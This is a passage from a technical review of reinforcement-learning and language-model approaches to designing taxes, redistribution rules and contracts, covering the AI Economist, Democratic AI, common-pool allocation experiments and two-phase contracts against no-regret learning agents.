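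*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) used reinforcement learning to train a planner, which sets tax rates, together with simulated workers. A second paper with the same main title (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) revised the experiments, and the journal version (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) added further analysis. The workers plan ahead over ten tax years. But they learn by trial and error while the planner is still learning, and nothing in their training rewards them for changing what the planner learns.

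The planner tries to raise social welfare instead of its own profit, and it returns all the tax revenue to the agents in equal shares. Limited liability does not apply, since a tax takes money away. Every agent faces the same tax schedule, but each chooses how much to earn and therefore how much tax to pay, so the schedule works much like a menu of contracts.

### Gather-Trade-Build

The main simulation, Gather-Trade-Build, uses a grid of 25 by 25 squares with four agents, or 40 by 40 with ten. The agents collect wood and stone, trade them for coins in an open market, and can build a house from one unit of wood and one of stone. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's fixed skill. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps. The agents act at every step, and the planner sets new tax rates at the start of each year.

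The planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and each rate applies only to the part of an income that falls inside its bracket. The brackets copy those of the 2018 US federal income tax, with $1,000 scaled to one coin. Rates run from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The planner observes each agent's coins and materials, the state of the market and the previous year's incomes, but not the agents' skill or effort.

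An agent's utility at any point in the run is

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L,

where C is the number of coins it has accumulated after tax, L is its total effort so far, and η is 0.23. Each further coin is worth a little less than the one before, about 0.35 units of utility to an agent with 100 coins and 0.20 to an agent with 1,000. Building a house costs 2.1 units of effort. Suppose an agent with 1,000 coins earns 20 coins per house. Without tax, a house gains it about 4.1 units of utility. At a marginal rate of 70% the gain is only about 1.9, even counting the quarter of the tax that comes back to it in a four-agent economy, so the agent stops building.

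The agents learned to specialise, though no rule required it. Those with little building skill gathered and sold materials, and the most skilled bought materials and built.

### What the planner maximises

Zheng and colleagues trained planners for two objectives. The utilitarian objective is an average of the agents' utilities, weighted by the inverse of their incomes so that poorer agents count for more. The other objective multiplies equality by productivity, which is the total number of coins. Equality is based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and runs from 0, when one agent owns everything, to 1, when all agents own the same amount.

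Multiplying out the second objective gives a weighted sum of the agents' coins. With four agents, it equals twice the poorest agent's coins, plus 4/3 of the next poorest agent's, plus 2/3 of the third agent's. The richest agent's coins have a weight of zero, so they add to the total only if they reach the others through tax or trade. Effort does not appear in the formula, whereas the utilitarian objective counts it as a cost.

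### Training both sides at once

When the planner and the agents learn at the same time, each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. A new tax schedule can make an agent's learned behavior unprofitable. Agents that have not yet learned to work produce low welfare under any schedule, so the planner learns nothing useful from them. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the difficulties one at a time.

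The agents first learn in an economy without taxes, where the cost of effort starts low and rises gradually. Most actions take effort and few earn money, so if agents faced the full cost while still acting more or less at random, they would learn to do nothing. Taxes come next, and the cap on marginal rates rises slowly from 10% to 100%. Without the cap, an untrained planner might take nearly all of an agent's income and discourage the agent from working just as it was learning how.

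The third measure is entropy regularisation, a bonus for random choices during training. The planner's bonus is large at first, so the agents face many different tax schedules and learn to respond to whichever is in force. The bonus then shrinks, and after about 30 million of the billion training steps the planner starts to favour rates that raise welfare. When Zheng and colleagues reduced the bonus too quickly, the planner failed to improve, partly because the agents' poor choices distorted its reward.

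The period of random taxes resembles Gerstgrasser and Parkes's method of training one follower against many random leaders. But here the agents keep learning while the planner collects its rewards, so training isn't guaranteed to reach a Stackelberg equilibrium. Separate runs in the same setting ended with similar schedules, which is the best evidence that training settles down. The median distance between two schedules was 0.15 within the same setting and 0.57 across different settings. The result is therefore repeatable, though several runs could still settle on the same mediocre schedule.

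### Comparison with the Saez formula

The main benchmark is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal rate at each income as

τ = (1 − G)/(1 − G + a·e).

G is the weight that the planner puts on people above that income, relative to the average person. The number a is larger when incomes thin out quickly towards the top. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep rises by 1%. The best rate is lower when people respond more strongly. With G = 0.4 and a = 2, for example, the formula gives a rate of 26% if e is 0.87 and 9% if e is 3.

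Zheng and colleagues first tested the planner in an economy that fits the formula's assumptions. Each of 100 agents chooses its hours once, at an hourly wage between about 1 and 159, and no agent's choice affects what another can earn. Effort costs give every agent the same elasticity, 0.4. The planner learned nearly the same tax schedule that the formula gives, with no statistically significant difference in welfare. Both did much better than the free market, which has no taxes, and the US federal schedule. This is their only experiment where the correct schedule is known from theory, so it is the best check on the training method.

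In Gather-Trade-Build, the learned schedules beat the formula. The table shows the gains on the open map, where agents can walk to every region.

| Number of agents | Gain in utilitarian welfare | Gain in equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

The planner also had the highest welfare in four other layouts, in which water cuts some of the ten agents off from the wood. All of its leads were statistically significant except one over the US schedule in equality times productivity. The free market always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality.

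In the 2020 paper, the learned policy scored 16% higher than the formula on equality times productivity. Zheng and colleagues estimated the formula's elasticity from the agents' behaviour in that paper, but in 2021 they searched for the value that made the formula perform best. The later gain of 12% is therefore over a stronger baseline, although other details of the simulation also changed.

A planner that beats the Saez formula may beat the best standard schedule by less, or not at all, because the US schedule often outperformed the formula on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. The formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities, so there is no particular reason to expect it to be optimal for equality times productivity.

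The learned schedule for four agents on the open map has its highest rates for income between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest in the brackets on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. Compared with the other schedules, it moved 46% more wealth from the most skilled agent to the rest, and the less skilled agents earned 9% more from trading. The schedule's shape changed with the layout and the objective, and Zheng and colleagues write that they have no intuitive explanation for it.

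### Why the estimated elasticity failed

Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity in the four-agent economy by training agents under a range of flat taxes and measuring how total income changed with the rate. The estimate was about 0.87. But when they tried many elasticities in the Saez formula, welfare was highest at about 3, which assumes that agents respond to taxes more than three times as strongly as the estimate implied.

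The formula treats each agent's response as independent of the others', which is false in Gather-Trade-Build. Only the most skilled agent earns enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins, but raising the rate there also reduces the incomes of the two least skilled agents. The most skilled agent builds less and buys less wood and stone, which lowers the price of materials. The formula leaves out this harm, so with the estimated elasticity it taxes high incomes too heavily. Assuming a higher elasticity lowers the rates and partly corrects the error.

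Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to interactions of this kind. Another possible cause is that agents can change when they earn as well as how much. Timing can greatly affect the total tax under a schedule with several rates, but not under a flat tax, where the bill depends only on total income. An estimate from flat taxes therefore cannot capture this response.

### Shifting income between years

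High-earning agents learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which reduced their total tax. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming to distinguish it from tax evasion, which involves concealing income, something the simulated agents cannot do.

In an invented example, the marginal tax rate is 10% on income up to 40 coins, 60% from 40 to 160, and 10% above 160. An agent earns 240 coins over two years.

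| Income in each year | Tax in year 1 | Tax in year 2 | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, then 120 | 52 | 52 | 104 |
| 30, then 210 | 3 | 81 | 84 |

The agent saves 49 coins in tax in the first year by moving 90 coins to the second, because most of those coins were in the 60% bracket. It pays only 29 more in the second year, because more than half of them fall in the 10% bracket above 160. Total revenue therefore drops by 20 coins. Four agents share the revenue equally, so each receives 5 less. The agent that moved the coins gains 15 overall, and each of the others loses 5.

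Making income uneven across years can lower total tax only if the marginal rate falls somewhere as income rises. If rates never fall, a coin moved from an average year into a richer one is taxed at least as heavily, so uneven incomes never reduce the total. Under the 2018 US rates, two years at 120 coins cost about 46 in tax, while 30 followed by 210 costs about 52. Zheng and colleagues saw no gaming under the US schedule, as this reasoning predicts. In the 2020 experiments, they saw gaming under both the Saez schedule and the learned one, which had lower rates on high incomes.

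Only agents that can earn well beyond the high-rate bracket benefit from a falling rate, which is why the gaming came from high earners. Under the invented schedule, an agent that earns 40 coins a year pays 8 in tax over two years, but it would pay 23 if it earned 10 one year and 70 the next.

Gaming the tax is also easier in the simulation than it would be for most people. Taxable income is the change in an agent's coins over the year, so an agent can stockpile wood and stone tax-free and build its houses later. Future rewards count for slightly less, but utility depends on accumulated coins, and the same effort lowers it by the same amount at any time. An agent therefore gains nothing from a steady income, unlike a person who has to pay rent every month.

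### How robust the learned schedule is

Zheng and colleagues describe their tax policies as robust to strategic behaviour. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the learned schedule achieved its gains while agents were gaming it. Those gains therefore already account for the losses from gaming. In the 2022 paper, the planner lost more revenue as gaming increased but still collected more than any of the other schedules did.

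However, agents can game the schedule only because some of its rates fall as income rises. The planner could have chosen rates that never fall, but presumably did not because low rates on high incomes encouraged enough building and trading to outweigh the lost tax. The experiments do not measure this trade-off. One way to measure it would be to apply the same schedule to average income over several years. In the worked example, the agent would then pay 104 however it timed its earnings, and comparing welfare with and without averaging would show how much the gaming reduces welfare.

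The agents in these results had also learned alongside the planner. Zheng and colleagues took their figures from the last 3,000 episodes of joint training. Apart from a trial with human participants, they did not report how the finished tax schedule performs with agents that had not trained with the planner. New agents might find better ways to exploit the schedule, as newly trained players did with Ivanov and colleagues' contracts in the smaller Coin Game.

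### Simpler planners do as well

In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether the planner's network needs any of the information it receives about the economy. They replaced all the planner's observations in Gather-Trade-Build with a fixed list of ones and retrained it. Its performance did not change over three runs. They concluded that the best tax rates in this economy can be static, so a network trained to react to events is an overly complicated way to find them.

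Static rates also prevent the ratchet effect, because an agent cannot lower its future taxes by earning less now. They do not appear to reduce welfare in this economy.

Gasztowtt and colleagues then compared several planners in three other simulations, where selfish agents do badly as a group unless someone changes their incentives. One planner was a simple bandit that usually repeats the best incentives found so far and occasionally tries others at random. It matched or beat the AI Economist's method in two of the three simulations. These tests did not include Gather-Trade-Build, where a bandit would have far more combinations of rates to search.

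The proposed method uses a language model to choose the incentives. The prompt contains a description of the problem and the incentives tried so far with their results, and the model generates the next ones to try without any change to its weights. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash both found good incentives in fewer trials than any of the five other methods, with little loss in final performance.

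### Larger economies

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the AI Economist's results "suggestive rather than decisive". The ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare, and the agents can respond only in ways the simulation allows. For example, they cannot emigrate or hide income.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by David Parkes, one of the AI Economist's creators, argues that simulations can provide evidence about policies no country has tried, which historical data cannot. But the less a simulation resembles real behaviour, the weaker that evidence is.

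Later work has mostly tried to make the economies larger and more realistic. Rawat describes TaxAI, a 2024 simulator fitted to US data, in which households also save, firms produce goods and a financial intermediary lends out the savings. Tax avoidance emerged there too, although nobody programmed it. Seven multi-agent learning methods all achieved higher welfare than the classical methods in the comparison.

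A planner from 2025 handles 1,000 households in the same simulator, compared with 100 in earlier work. It uses a mean-field approximation, in which each household responds to the distribution of behaviour in the whole population, rather than modelling every pair of households. For 1,000 households, this reduces the number of interactions from about a million to about a thousand. Training alternates between the households and the planner, much as in Ivanov and colleagues' algorithm. The AI Economist instead trains both together.

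Rawat reports that this planner's policy produced four times the output per person of the Saez formula and nineteen times that of the 2022 US federal schedule. No tax reform could plausibly multiply a real economy's output by nineteen. Gains this large suggest that the simulated economy performs extremely badly under the standard schedules, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a learned tax could add elsewhere. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) continues this line of work.

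### Workers and planners built from language models

Other projects replace the trained agents with language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) does so to imitate human responses to taxes more closely than fixed rules can, and adjusts the tax rates as the simulated people react. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for both the planner and up to 100 workers. The planner and workers all run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model whose weights stay fixed, so they learn only from the past choices and results recorded in their prompts.

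Each worker has a fixed skill, drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data, and a written persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who regards high taxes as a punishment for success. Workers choose their weekly hours, and their income is skill times hours. The planner can change the tax rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points a year. In one version, the workers have a standard utility function much like the one in Gather-Trade-Build. In the other, a language model also judges whether the worker would be satisfied with its taxes, and dissatisfaction reduces the worker's utility. If the taxes are one bracket out of line with the persona's wishes, the worker's utility is halved.

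As in the AI Economist, the planner has to wait for the workers to adapt before it evaluates a tax schedule. The planner reached 62% of the best achievable welfare with 8-step tax years and 90% with 128-step years, although the runs with longer years also had more steps in total. Extending the year to 256 steps brought no further improvement. The workers stopped gaining from adjustments within about 120 steps of a tax change.

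The planner's performance also depended on its prompt. In a separate test, the planner reached 85% of the best welfare when instructed both to explore new rates and to settle on the best ones found. It reached 78% without the instruction to explore and 63% without the instruction to settle.

The Saez-based schedule did better than the language-model planner in both of the detailed comparisons by Karten and colleagues, although their abstract reports an improvement over Saez solutions. With the seven US brackets and workers who could be dissatisfied, the planner raised welfare by 93% over the US rates, and the Saez-based schedule raised it by 114%. The other comparison used three brackets and standard utilities. Karten and colleagues obtained the Saez-based schedules by making small changes to the language model's own schedule and measuring the effects, so the conventional method improved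 on a good starting point that the language model had found.

This fits Zheng and colleagues' explanation of why the formula did badly in Gather-Trade-Build. Karten and colleagues' workers do not trade with one another, so a tax on one worker does not lower the price another receives. The large gains over the US rates are harder to interpret because, in the seven-bracket test, the planner could raise welfare by choosing rates that a language model judged a persona would like, whatever their effect on work and income.

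Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly voted each other into office and set taxes that suited them both, which left the third with about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when a new planner happened to propose a good tax schedule and drifted when the winner proposed a poor one.

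## How learned incentives fare with people and unfamiliar agents

A learned policy is at best optimal against the agent responses seen in training. Because the principal's payoff can jump, the policy can perform much worse with a slightly different agent. In the three-action example, a payment of 3 no longer induces action 3 if that action costs the real agent 2.1 instead of 2. The principal then earns 2.5, but could have earned 3.25 by paying 3.3.

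A principal that doesn't know which agent it will face could pay 3.3 every time and be sure of earning 3.25. Paying 3 earns it 3.5 from the lower-cost agent and 2.5 from the higher-cost one, so paying 3.3 is better on average if more than a quarter of agents have the higher cost.

People differ from simulated agents in their costs, and they also make mistakes, care about fairness and learn at different speeds. In nearly all the tests below, the agents respond to the incentives they face and have no reason to influence what the principal learns.

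### A learned tax on human players

The 2020 AI Economist paper includes a trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Zheng and colleagues took a single tax schedule from a planner that had done well with simulated agents and, without further training the planner, applied it to people. The schedule, which they called Camelback because of its shape, taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins more heavily than the alternatives did.

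Zheng and colleagues had to simplify the game for human players. They removed trading because every interface they tried was too hard to use. Only building took effort, and it took 50% more than in the simulation. Each game lasted five minutes, with ten tax years of 30 seconds, and the screen showed how many more houses would be worth building that year. People earned less than the simulated agents, so the researchers divided all the income bracket thresholds by three.

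Participants played in groups of four under no taxes, the US federal schedule, the Saez schedule and Camelback, in random order. They received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility in the game. The first batch had 58 participants and 57 games, and the second had 57 participants and 68 games. Zheng and colleagues left out 14 of the 125 games because total income was below 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign that players had connection problems or weren't taking part properly.

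In the first batch, Camelback did about as well as the Saez schedule on the product of equality and productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. In the second batch, it scored significantly higher than all three alternatives on welfare weighted towards poorer players.

These results are encouraging but not very precise. The statistical test for the first batch compared individuals, but all four players in a game share the same score for equality times productivity, so the test counted one result up to four times. The second batch compared whole groups, which avoids this problem but left only about 15 games per tax system. Dropping games with low total income could also favour a tax that discourages work, because it would remove that tax's worst games.

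The Saez rates also came from the simulation, so rates fitted to the participants' own responses might have done better. The trial had no trading, so it could not test whether trade between players explains the formula's poor results in the simulation. It also did not test a planner that changes its rates as the economy changes.

Some players blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated agents had not done. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the lack of trading partly explains this behavior, because agents that can trade may profit from one another's work.

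### Redistribution chosen by vote

The Mechanical Turk trial used people only to test a finished policy. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) also used human data to train one. Its game has four players and ten rounds. In each round, every player receives coins and decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players. One player, the head, always receives 10 coins a round, and the other three receive equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each.

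It is hard to find a rule that most players like and that still gives the head a reason to contribute. Suppose the head receives 10 coins, the other three players receive 2 each, and the rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their coins each player contributes. If everyone contributes everything, the fund grows from 16 to 25.6 coins and each player gets 6.4. But the head would do better to contribute nothing and keep its 10 coins, which would leave the other three with 3.2 each.

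Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing under various rules. They trained neural networks to imitate how these people played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from the imitations. They tested that rule on new players, added the data and repeated the process. In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use for further paid rounds.

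| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back its own contribution plus 60% | 60.8% |
| Shares based on the fraction of coins contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated rational players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned money for each vote they won. The learned rule rewarded players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Its closest rival was a similar rule without this penalty. When the other three players received only 2 coins each, the learned rule got 47.4% of the votes against that rival, not significantly different from a tie.

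The most direct test of a change in population is the comparison with the rational players, because Koster and colleagues trained both rules by the same method and changed only the simulated players. The rule trained on rational players paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who can outvote the head. But human heads soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less, so the rational model was misleading in this unequal game. It was adequate when all four players received the same number of coins, since the two rules were then about equally popular.

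Human data may not always be necessary. Tacchetti and colleagues describe another project that trained a rule for this game on simulated players, which adapted quickly while the rule changed slowly. That rule also encouraged people to contribute.

One problem with training on imitations is that the recorded players were responding to older and possibly worse rules. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox because the designer needs a good model of people to find a good rule, but needs the good rule to collect the right data for that model. HCMD-zero, a method they review, starts with a random rule, then repeatedly collects votes, trains imitations and improves the rule. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

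### Sharing a common pool

In a more demanding game, each round depends on earlier ones. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave a planner a pool of 200 units to allocate among four players. Each player keeps some of its allocation and returns the rest, which grows by 40%. The pool can't exceed 200 units and stays empty once it reaches zero. If the planner hands out a full pool and the players return five sevenths of it, the pool refills completely and the players keep about 57 units between them, though each would earn more in that round by returning nothing.

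The two obvious allocation rules both fail. Equal allocations let players return nothing and rely on the others, so the pool usually runs out. Allocations in proportion to what each player last returned penalize this too harshly: a player that returns nothing once receives nothing from then on, with no way to regain a share.

Koster and colleagues again trained networks to imitate people, then trained a planner to maximise the total the imitations kept. They tested it on 160 new groups, 40 for each of four rules. The games lasted 40 rounds, though the players didn't know this in advance.

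| Rule | Inequality (Gini index) | Games that lasted all 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | about 0.1 | 5%, all with four active players |
| Half equal, half proportional | about 0.1 | 30%, all with four active players |
| Proportional | just under 0.4 | 60%, none with four active players |
| Learned planner | just over 0.2 | 65%, most with four active players |

Under the learned planner, players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. The planner typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It also allocated more equally when the pool was full.

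Koster and colleagues used this behaviour to build a simple rule that they could explain to players. It mixes the equal and proportional rules, giving the equal one a weight of (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool. The weight is 1 when the pool is full, about 0.32 at 190 units and nearly zero at 150. The pool therefore has to recover before excluded players receive much.

In a second experiment, the simple rule produced about the same total as the learned planner, with less inequality. Koster and colleagues then trained a new planner on imitations of players who had experienced these better rules. When the new planner and the simple rule were tested with 80 groups each, the planner produced a higher total, but again with more inequality. Players preferred the simple rule, which they considered fairer and easier to understand.

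The imitations also predicted how people would respond to the simple rule, although their training data contained no games played under it. This is good evidence for the method, but the new rule was not very different from the old ones. Like the rules in the training data, it always mixes equal and proportional allocations, and only the way the mixture changes with the pool is new. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that imitations can perform poorly outside their training data and cannot predict when a whole group will shift from one equilibrium to another, as when telephones spread suddenly once enough people own one.

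*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (June 2026) studies this problem on a network. Each participant is also a local pool, and the planner must sustain cooperation among neighbours whose groups overlap.

### Preparing for the worst response

Without data on the real population, the principal can train for a range of possible agents, for example by preparing for the most harmful of them. As with nudging, the principal allows a margin for errors in the agent's estimated payoffs. If the simulated payoffs are wrong by at most δ, a principal that can cope with every 2δ-approximate best response can also cope with the real agent.

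ERMAS, a method by Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021), applies this idea to simulations with several agents. It trains the principal against the worst behaviour in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing its own strategy. In tax simulations based on the AI Economist, this raised social welfare by up to 15% when the agents' risk aversion differed from the level assumed in training.

The simulated economy may also be wrong. Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies in a simulation with households, firms, a central bank and a government. Changes to the simulation made the policies noticeably less effective. Adversarial training, which exposes a policy to deliberately difficult conditions, made the policies more resilient, even to kinds of change absent from the training.

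These methods require choosing how much variation to allow. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2025) lists this choice among the field's open problems. A range that is too narrow may leave out the people the policy will be used with, while one that is too wide makes the principal pay for protection it doesn't need, as when it pays 3.3 to an agent that would have worked for 3.

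### Learning to adapt quickly

A principal can learn to adjust to each new agent instead of choosing one cautious policy. *MERMAIDE* (Banerjee, Phade and colleagues, 2023) studies a principal that wants an agent to choose a particular action and can change the agent's rewards at a cost. The agent is itself learning which action gives the highest reward. The principal sees the agent's actions but not its original rewards or its learning method.

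MERMAIDE has two neural networks. One predicts the agent's next action from its past actions and the principal's past interventions. The other uses this prediction to decide how much to intervene. Banerjee and colleagues train the second network by meta-learning, which looks for a starting policy that improves quickly with a little practice:

1. For each training agent, the principal makes a copy of its current policy, plays an episode with the agent and updates the copy.
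2. It plays another episode with the updated copy.
3. It then changes the original policy in the direction that would have improved the results of these second episodes.

Meta-training helped in a simple game where the agent earns u from cooperating and 1 − u from defecting. The principal earns 1 if the agent cooperates, and can spend 0.75 to make cooperation the better choice. It should do so only when u is below one half. After one practice episode with a new agent, the meta-trained principal learned when to intervene, while one trained by ordinary policy gradients did not. Meta-training took longer when the principal saw only a noisy version of u.

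The main test used 15 agents for training and 10 for testing, each with ten actions and with rewards that differed between agents. Some agents used a UCB rule with a setting that controls how much they explore. The principal's score was the number of rounds, out of 200, in which the agent chose the desired action, minus the cost of intervening. Each principal in the table had one practice episode with each test agent.

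| Training agents | Test agents | No intervention | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Meta-learning only | Prediction only | MERMAIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore little | Explore little | 3 | 119 | 133 | 123 | 154 |
| Explore little | Explore a lot | 12 | 77 | 77 | 75 | 87 |
| Explore a lot | Explore little | 3 | 103 | 124 | 100 | 132 |
| Explore a lot | Explore a lot | 12 | 74 | 80 | 74 | 99 |

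A MERMAIDE principal trained on agents that explore little scores 154 with such agents but 87 with agents that explore a lot. Most of this drop occurs because agents that explore a lot are harder to influence. A principal trained on these agents scores 99 with them, so training on the wrong group accounts for 12 points of the loss. When a principal trained on agents that explore a lot faces agents that explore little, training on the wrong group lowers its score by 22 points.

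The practice episode helped less consistently. It raised the score from 115 to 132 for a principal trained on agents that explore a lot and tested on agents that explore little. With the groups reversed, the principal scored 89 without practice and 87 with it, so its advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning came entirely from the training.

The principal had more trouble with agents that used a different learning method than with agents that explored a different amount. Banerjee and colleagues trained a principal called MERMAIDE on UCB agents and tested it, without practice, on agents that choose at random in a fixed share of rounds. MERMAIDE scored 103 when that share was 10% and 67 when it was 20%. At higher shares, it no longer outscored the principal that used prediction without meta-learning.

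MERMAIDE also benefits from an agent that forgets everything between episodes, so the principal can practise on it and then start again. A government or employer would not have this advantage, because people would remember the practice round. MERMAIDE's results are purely experimental. In *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, Liu and Ratliff (2025) take a theoretical approach to a related problem and design algorithms for a principal whose agent is still learning and sometimes explores arbitrarily.

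### Unfamiliar behaviour and deliberate gaming

A policy can fail because people differ from the simulated agents, or because they understand the policy and exploit it. More realistic training data help with the first problem but may not solve the second. Tacchetti and colleagues note that neither a learned mechanism nor the process of learning it is guaranteed to withstand strategic behaviour. Someone might train a participant to disrupt a finished mechanism. People who know their behaviour will become training data may also change it to influence the final rules.

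The human experiments provide some evidence on the first of these risks. In a fourth experiment with the common pool, 80 new groups played three games in a row. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round. From the first game to the third, the total that players kept rose under the learned planner and fell under the proportional rule. If players had been learning to exploit the planner at the group's expense, the total should have fallen under the planner too. But three short games are a weak test compared with years under the same tax system, and no one trained an opponent specifically to beat the planner.

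The experiments did not test whether people would try to mislead the planner while it was learning. In the voting study, Koster and colleagues used exclusion lists to keep people from taking part more than once. Participants whose choices trained the rule therefore had little to gain from influencing it, since other people would play under it. A taxpayer or long-term employee, by contrast, would be subject to rules that their own behaviour helped to set.

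## Agents that run a learning algorithm

An agent that has to learn its best response may be a person or software. A new employee gradually discovers how much effort the job takes and which results the boss rewards. Advertisers who bid for space on a search engine also have to learn, and many now leave the bidding to learning software. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) cites an earlier finding that bids on Microsoft's Bing largely fit no-regret learning.

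In this section, the agent follows a learning algorithm and does not try to influence later contracts. The principal knows the agent's costs, the outcome probabilities and the kind of algorithm the agent uses.

### What the algorithms guarantee

A no-regret algorithm ensures that, over a large number of rounds T, the agent could not have earned noticeably more per round by repeating any single action under the same contracts.

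Guruganesh and colleagues concentrate on mean-based algorithms. An algorithm is mean-based if it takes an action with probability at most κ whenever that action would have earned over κT less so far than the best action, where T is the number of rounds and κ shrinks towards zero as T grows. Examples include multiplicative weights, which makes an action more likely each time it does well, and EXP3, which works even if the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took.

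The agent's payoff from an action is a weighted sum of the payments minus a cost, so the action's total payoff over past rounds depends only on the average contract so far. A mean-based agent therefore best-responds to the average of the contracts it has received. If the principal never changes the contract, the agent settles on its best response to that contract.

Having no swap regret is a stricter requirement because it also rules out gains from choosing a separate replacement for each action and applying it wherever that action appears in the agent's record.

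### The two-phase contract

Guruganesh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task that is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

| Action | Cost to agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 |

With only two outcomes, the principal loses nothing by using linear contracts. If it pays the agent a share α of the reward from each success, the three actions earn the agent 0, α/2 − 1/6 and α − 1/2. The agent switches from action 1 to action 2 when α reaches 1/3, and to action 3 when α reaches 2/3. The principal earns 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 per round at the first switch and 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 at the second, which is the most it can earn with any fixed contract.

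Now suppose the principal offers slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and nothing afterwards. The table shows the agent's totals for a 1,200-round task.

| After round | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 100 | just over 100 |
| 900 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −200 |

In the first half, the agent takes action 3. Once the payments stop, each round lowers the total for action 3 by 1/2 and the total for action 2 by 1/6. The agent switches to action 2 almost at once and stays there, because the total for action 2 remains above zero until the last round. The principal earns 1/3 per round in the first half and 1/2 per round in the second, when it pays nothing. Its average is 5/12, a quarter more than under the best fixed contract. The agent earns 100 in the first half and loses all of it in the second.

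The agent's ordinary regret is close to zero, because its total payoff was about 0 and no single action would have done better over the whole period. But if it had replaced every use of action 2 with action 1, it would have saved 1/6 in each of 600 rounds, so its swap regret is about 100, or T/12.

The principal cannot exploit an agent with no swap regret in this way. If the rounds are grouped by the action the agent took, an agent with almost no swap regret chose close to a best response to the average contract in each group. The principal could have earned about as much in each group by offering that average contract throughout, and no fixed contract earns more than 1/3. The agent in the example does have swap regret, because the average contract in the rounds with action 2 pays nothing, and the best response to that contract is to do nothing.

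If the agent has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning protects it just as well. Replacing every use of one action with the other means playing a single action throughout, and ordinary regret already measures performance against that.

### Where two phases are enough

Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract because the agent moves down through its actions once the pay stops. They prove that, against a mean-based agent, some free-fall contract is optimal for the principal among all sequences of linear contracts.

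The main step of the proof considers a principal that lowers the share gradually instead of stopping payment. Such a principal could pay the same total share by first paying a higher share, just enough to hold the agent at the border between two actions, and then paying nothing. With a tiny extra payment, it gets the more productive action for as long as the agent stays at the border, and it keeps part of the additional reward. Repeating this change moves all the payments into the first phase.

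The best free-fall contract is also easy to find. Its first share and its average share at the end can always be points where the agent switches actions, so the principal only has to compare every pair of such points.

The theorem also covers nonlinear contracts if the principal changes them only by multiplying all the payments by the same number. It fails when the principal can vary the payments separately. Guruganesh and colleagues searched many problems by computer and found one with four actions and four outcomes where the best free-fall contract earns at most 0.753 per round and another sequence earns at least 0.764. Nobody knows an efficient method for finding the best sequence in such problems, or whether any algorithm can always find it. Zhao cites a related result that, in general games, even computing a nearly optimal way to manipulate multiplicative weights is NP-hard.

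### When both sides gain

In the three-action example, the agent ends up with nothing, whereas a fixed share of 2/3 would have earned it 1/6 per round. But if action 3 costs even slightly more than 1/2, the best fixed share is 1/3, which also leaves the agent with nothing. In that case, the two-phase contract benefits the principal without hurting the agent.

The agent can even do better under a two-phase contract than under the best fixed one. In an invented example, a success is worth 16, and the agent has four actions with success chances of 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 1 and costs of 0, 0.4, 2.8 and 9.2. The best fixed contract pays the agent 10% of the value of a success, just enough to induce the second action. Shares of 60% and 80% would induce the third and fourth actions, but the principal would keep only 3.2 on average in each case. The best two-phase contract pays 80% for three quarters of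 the rounds and then nothing.

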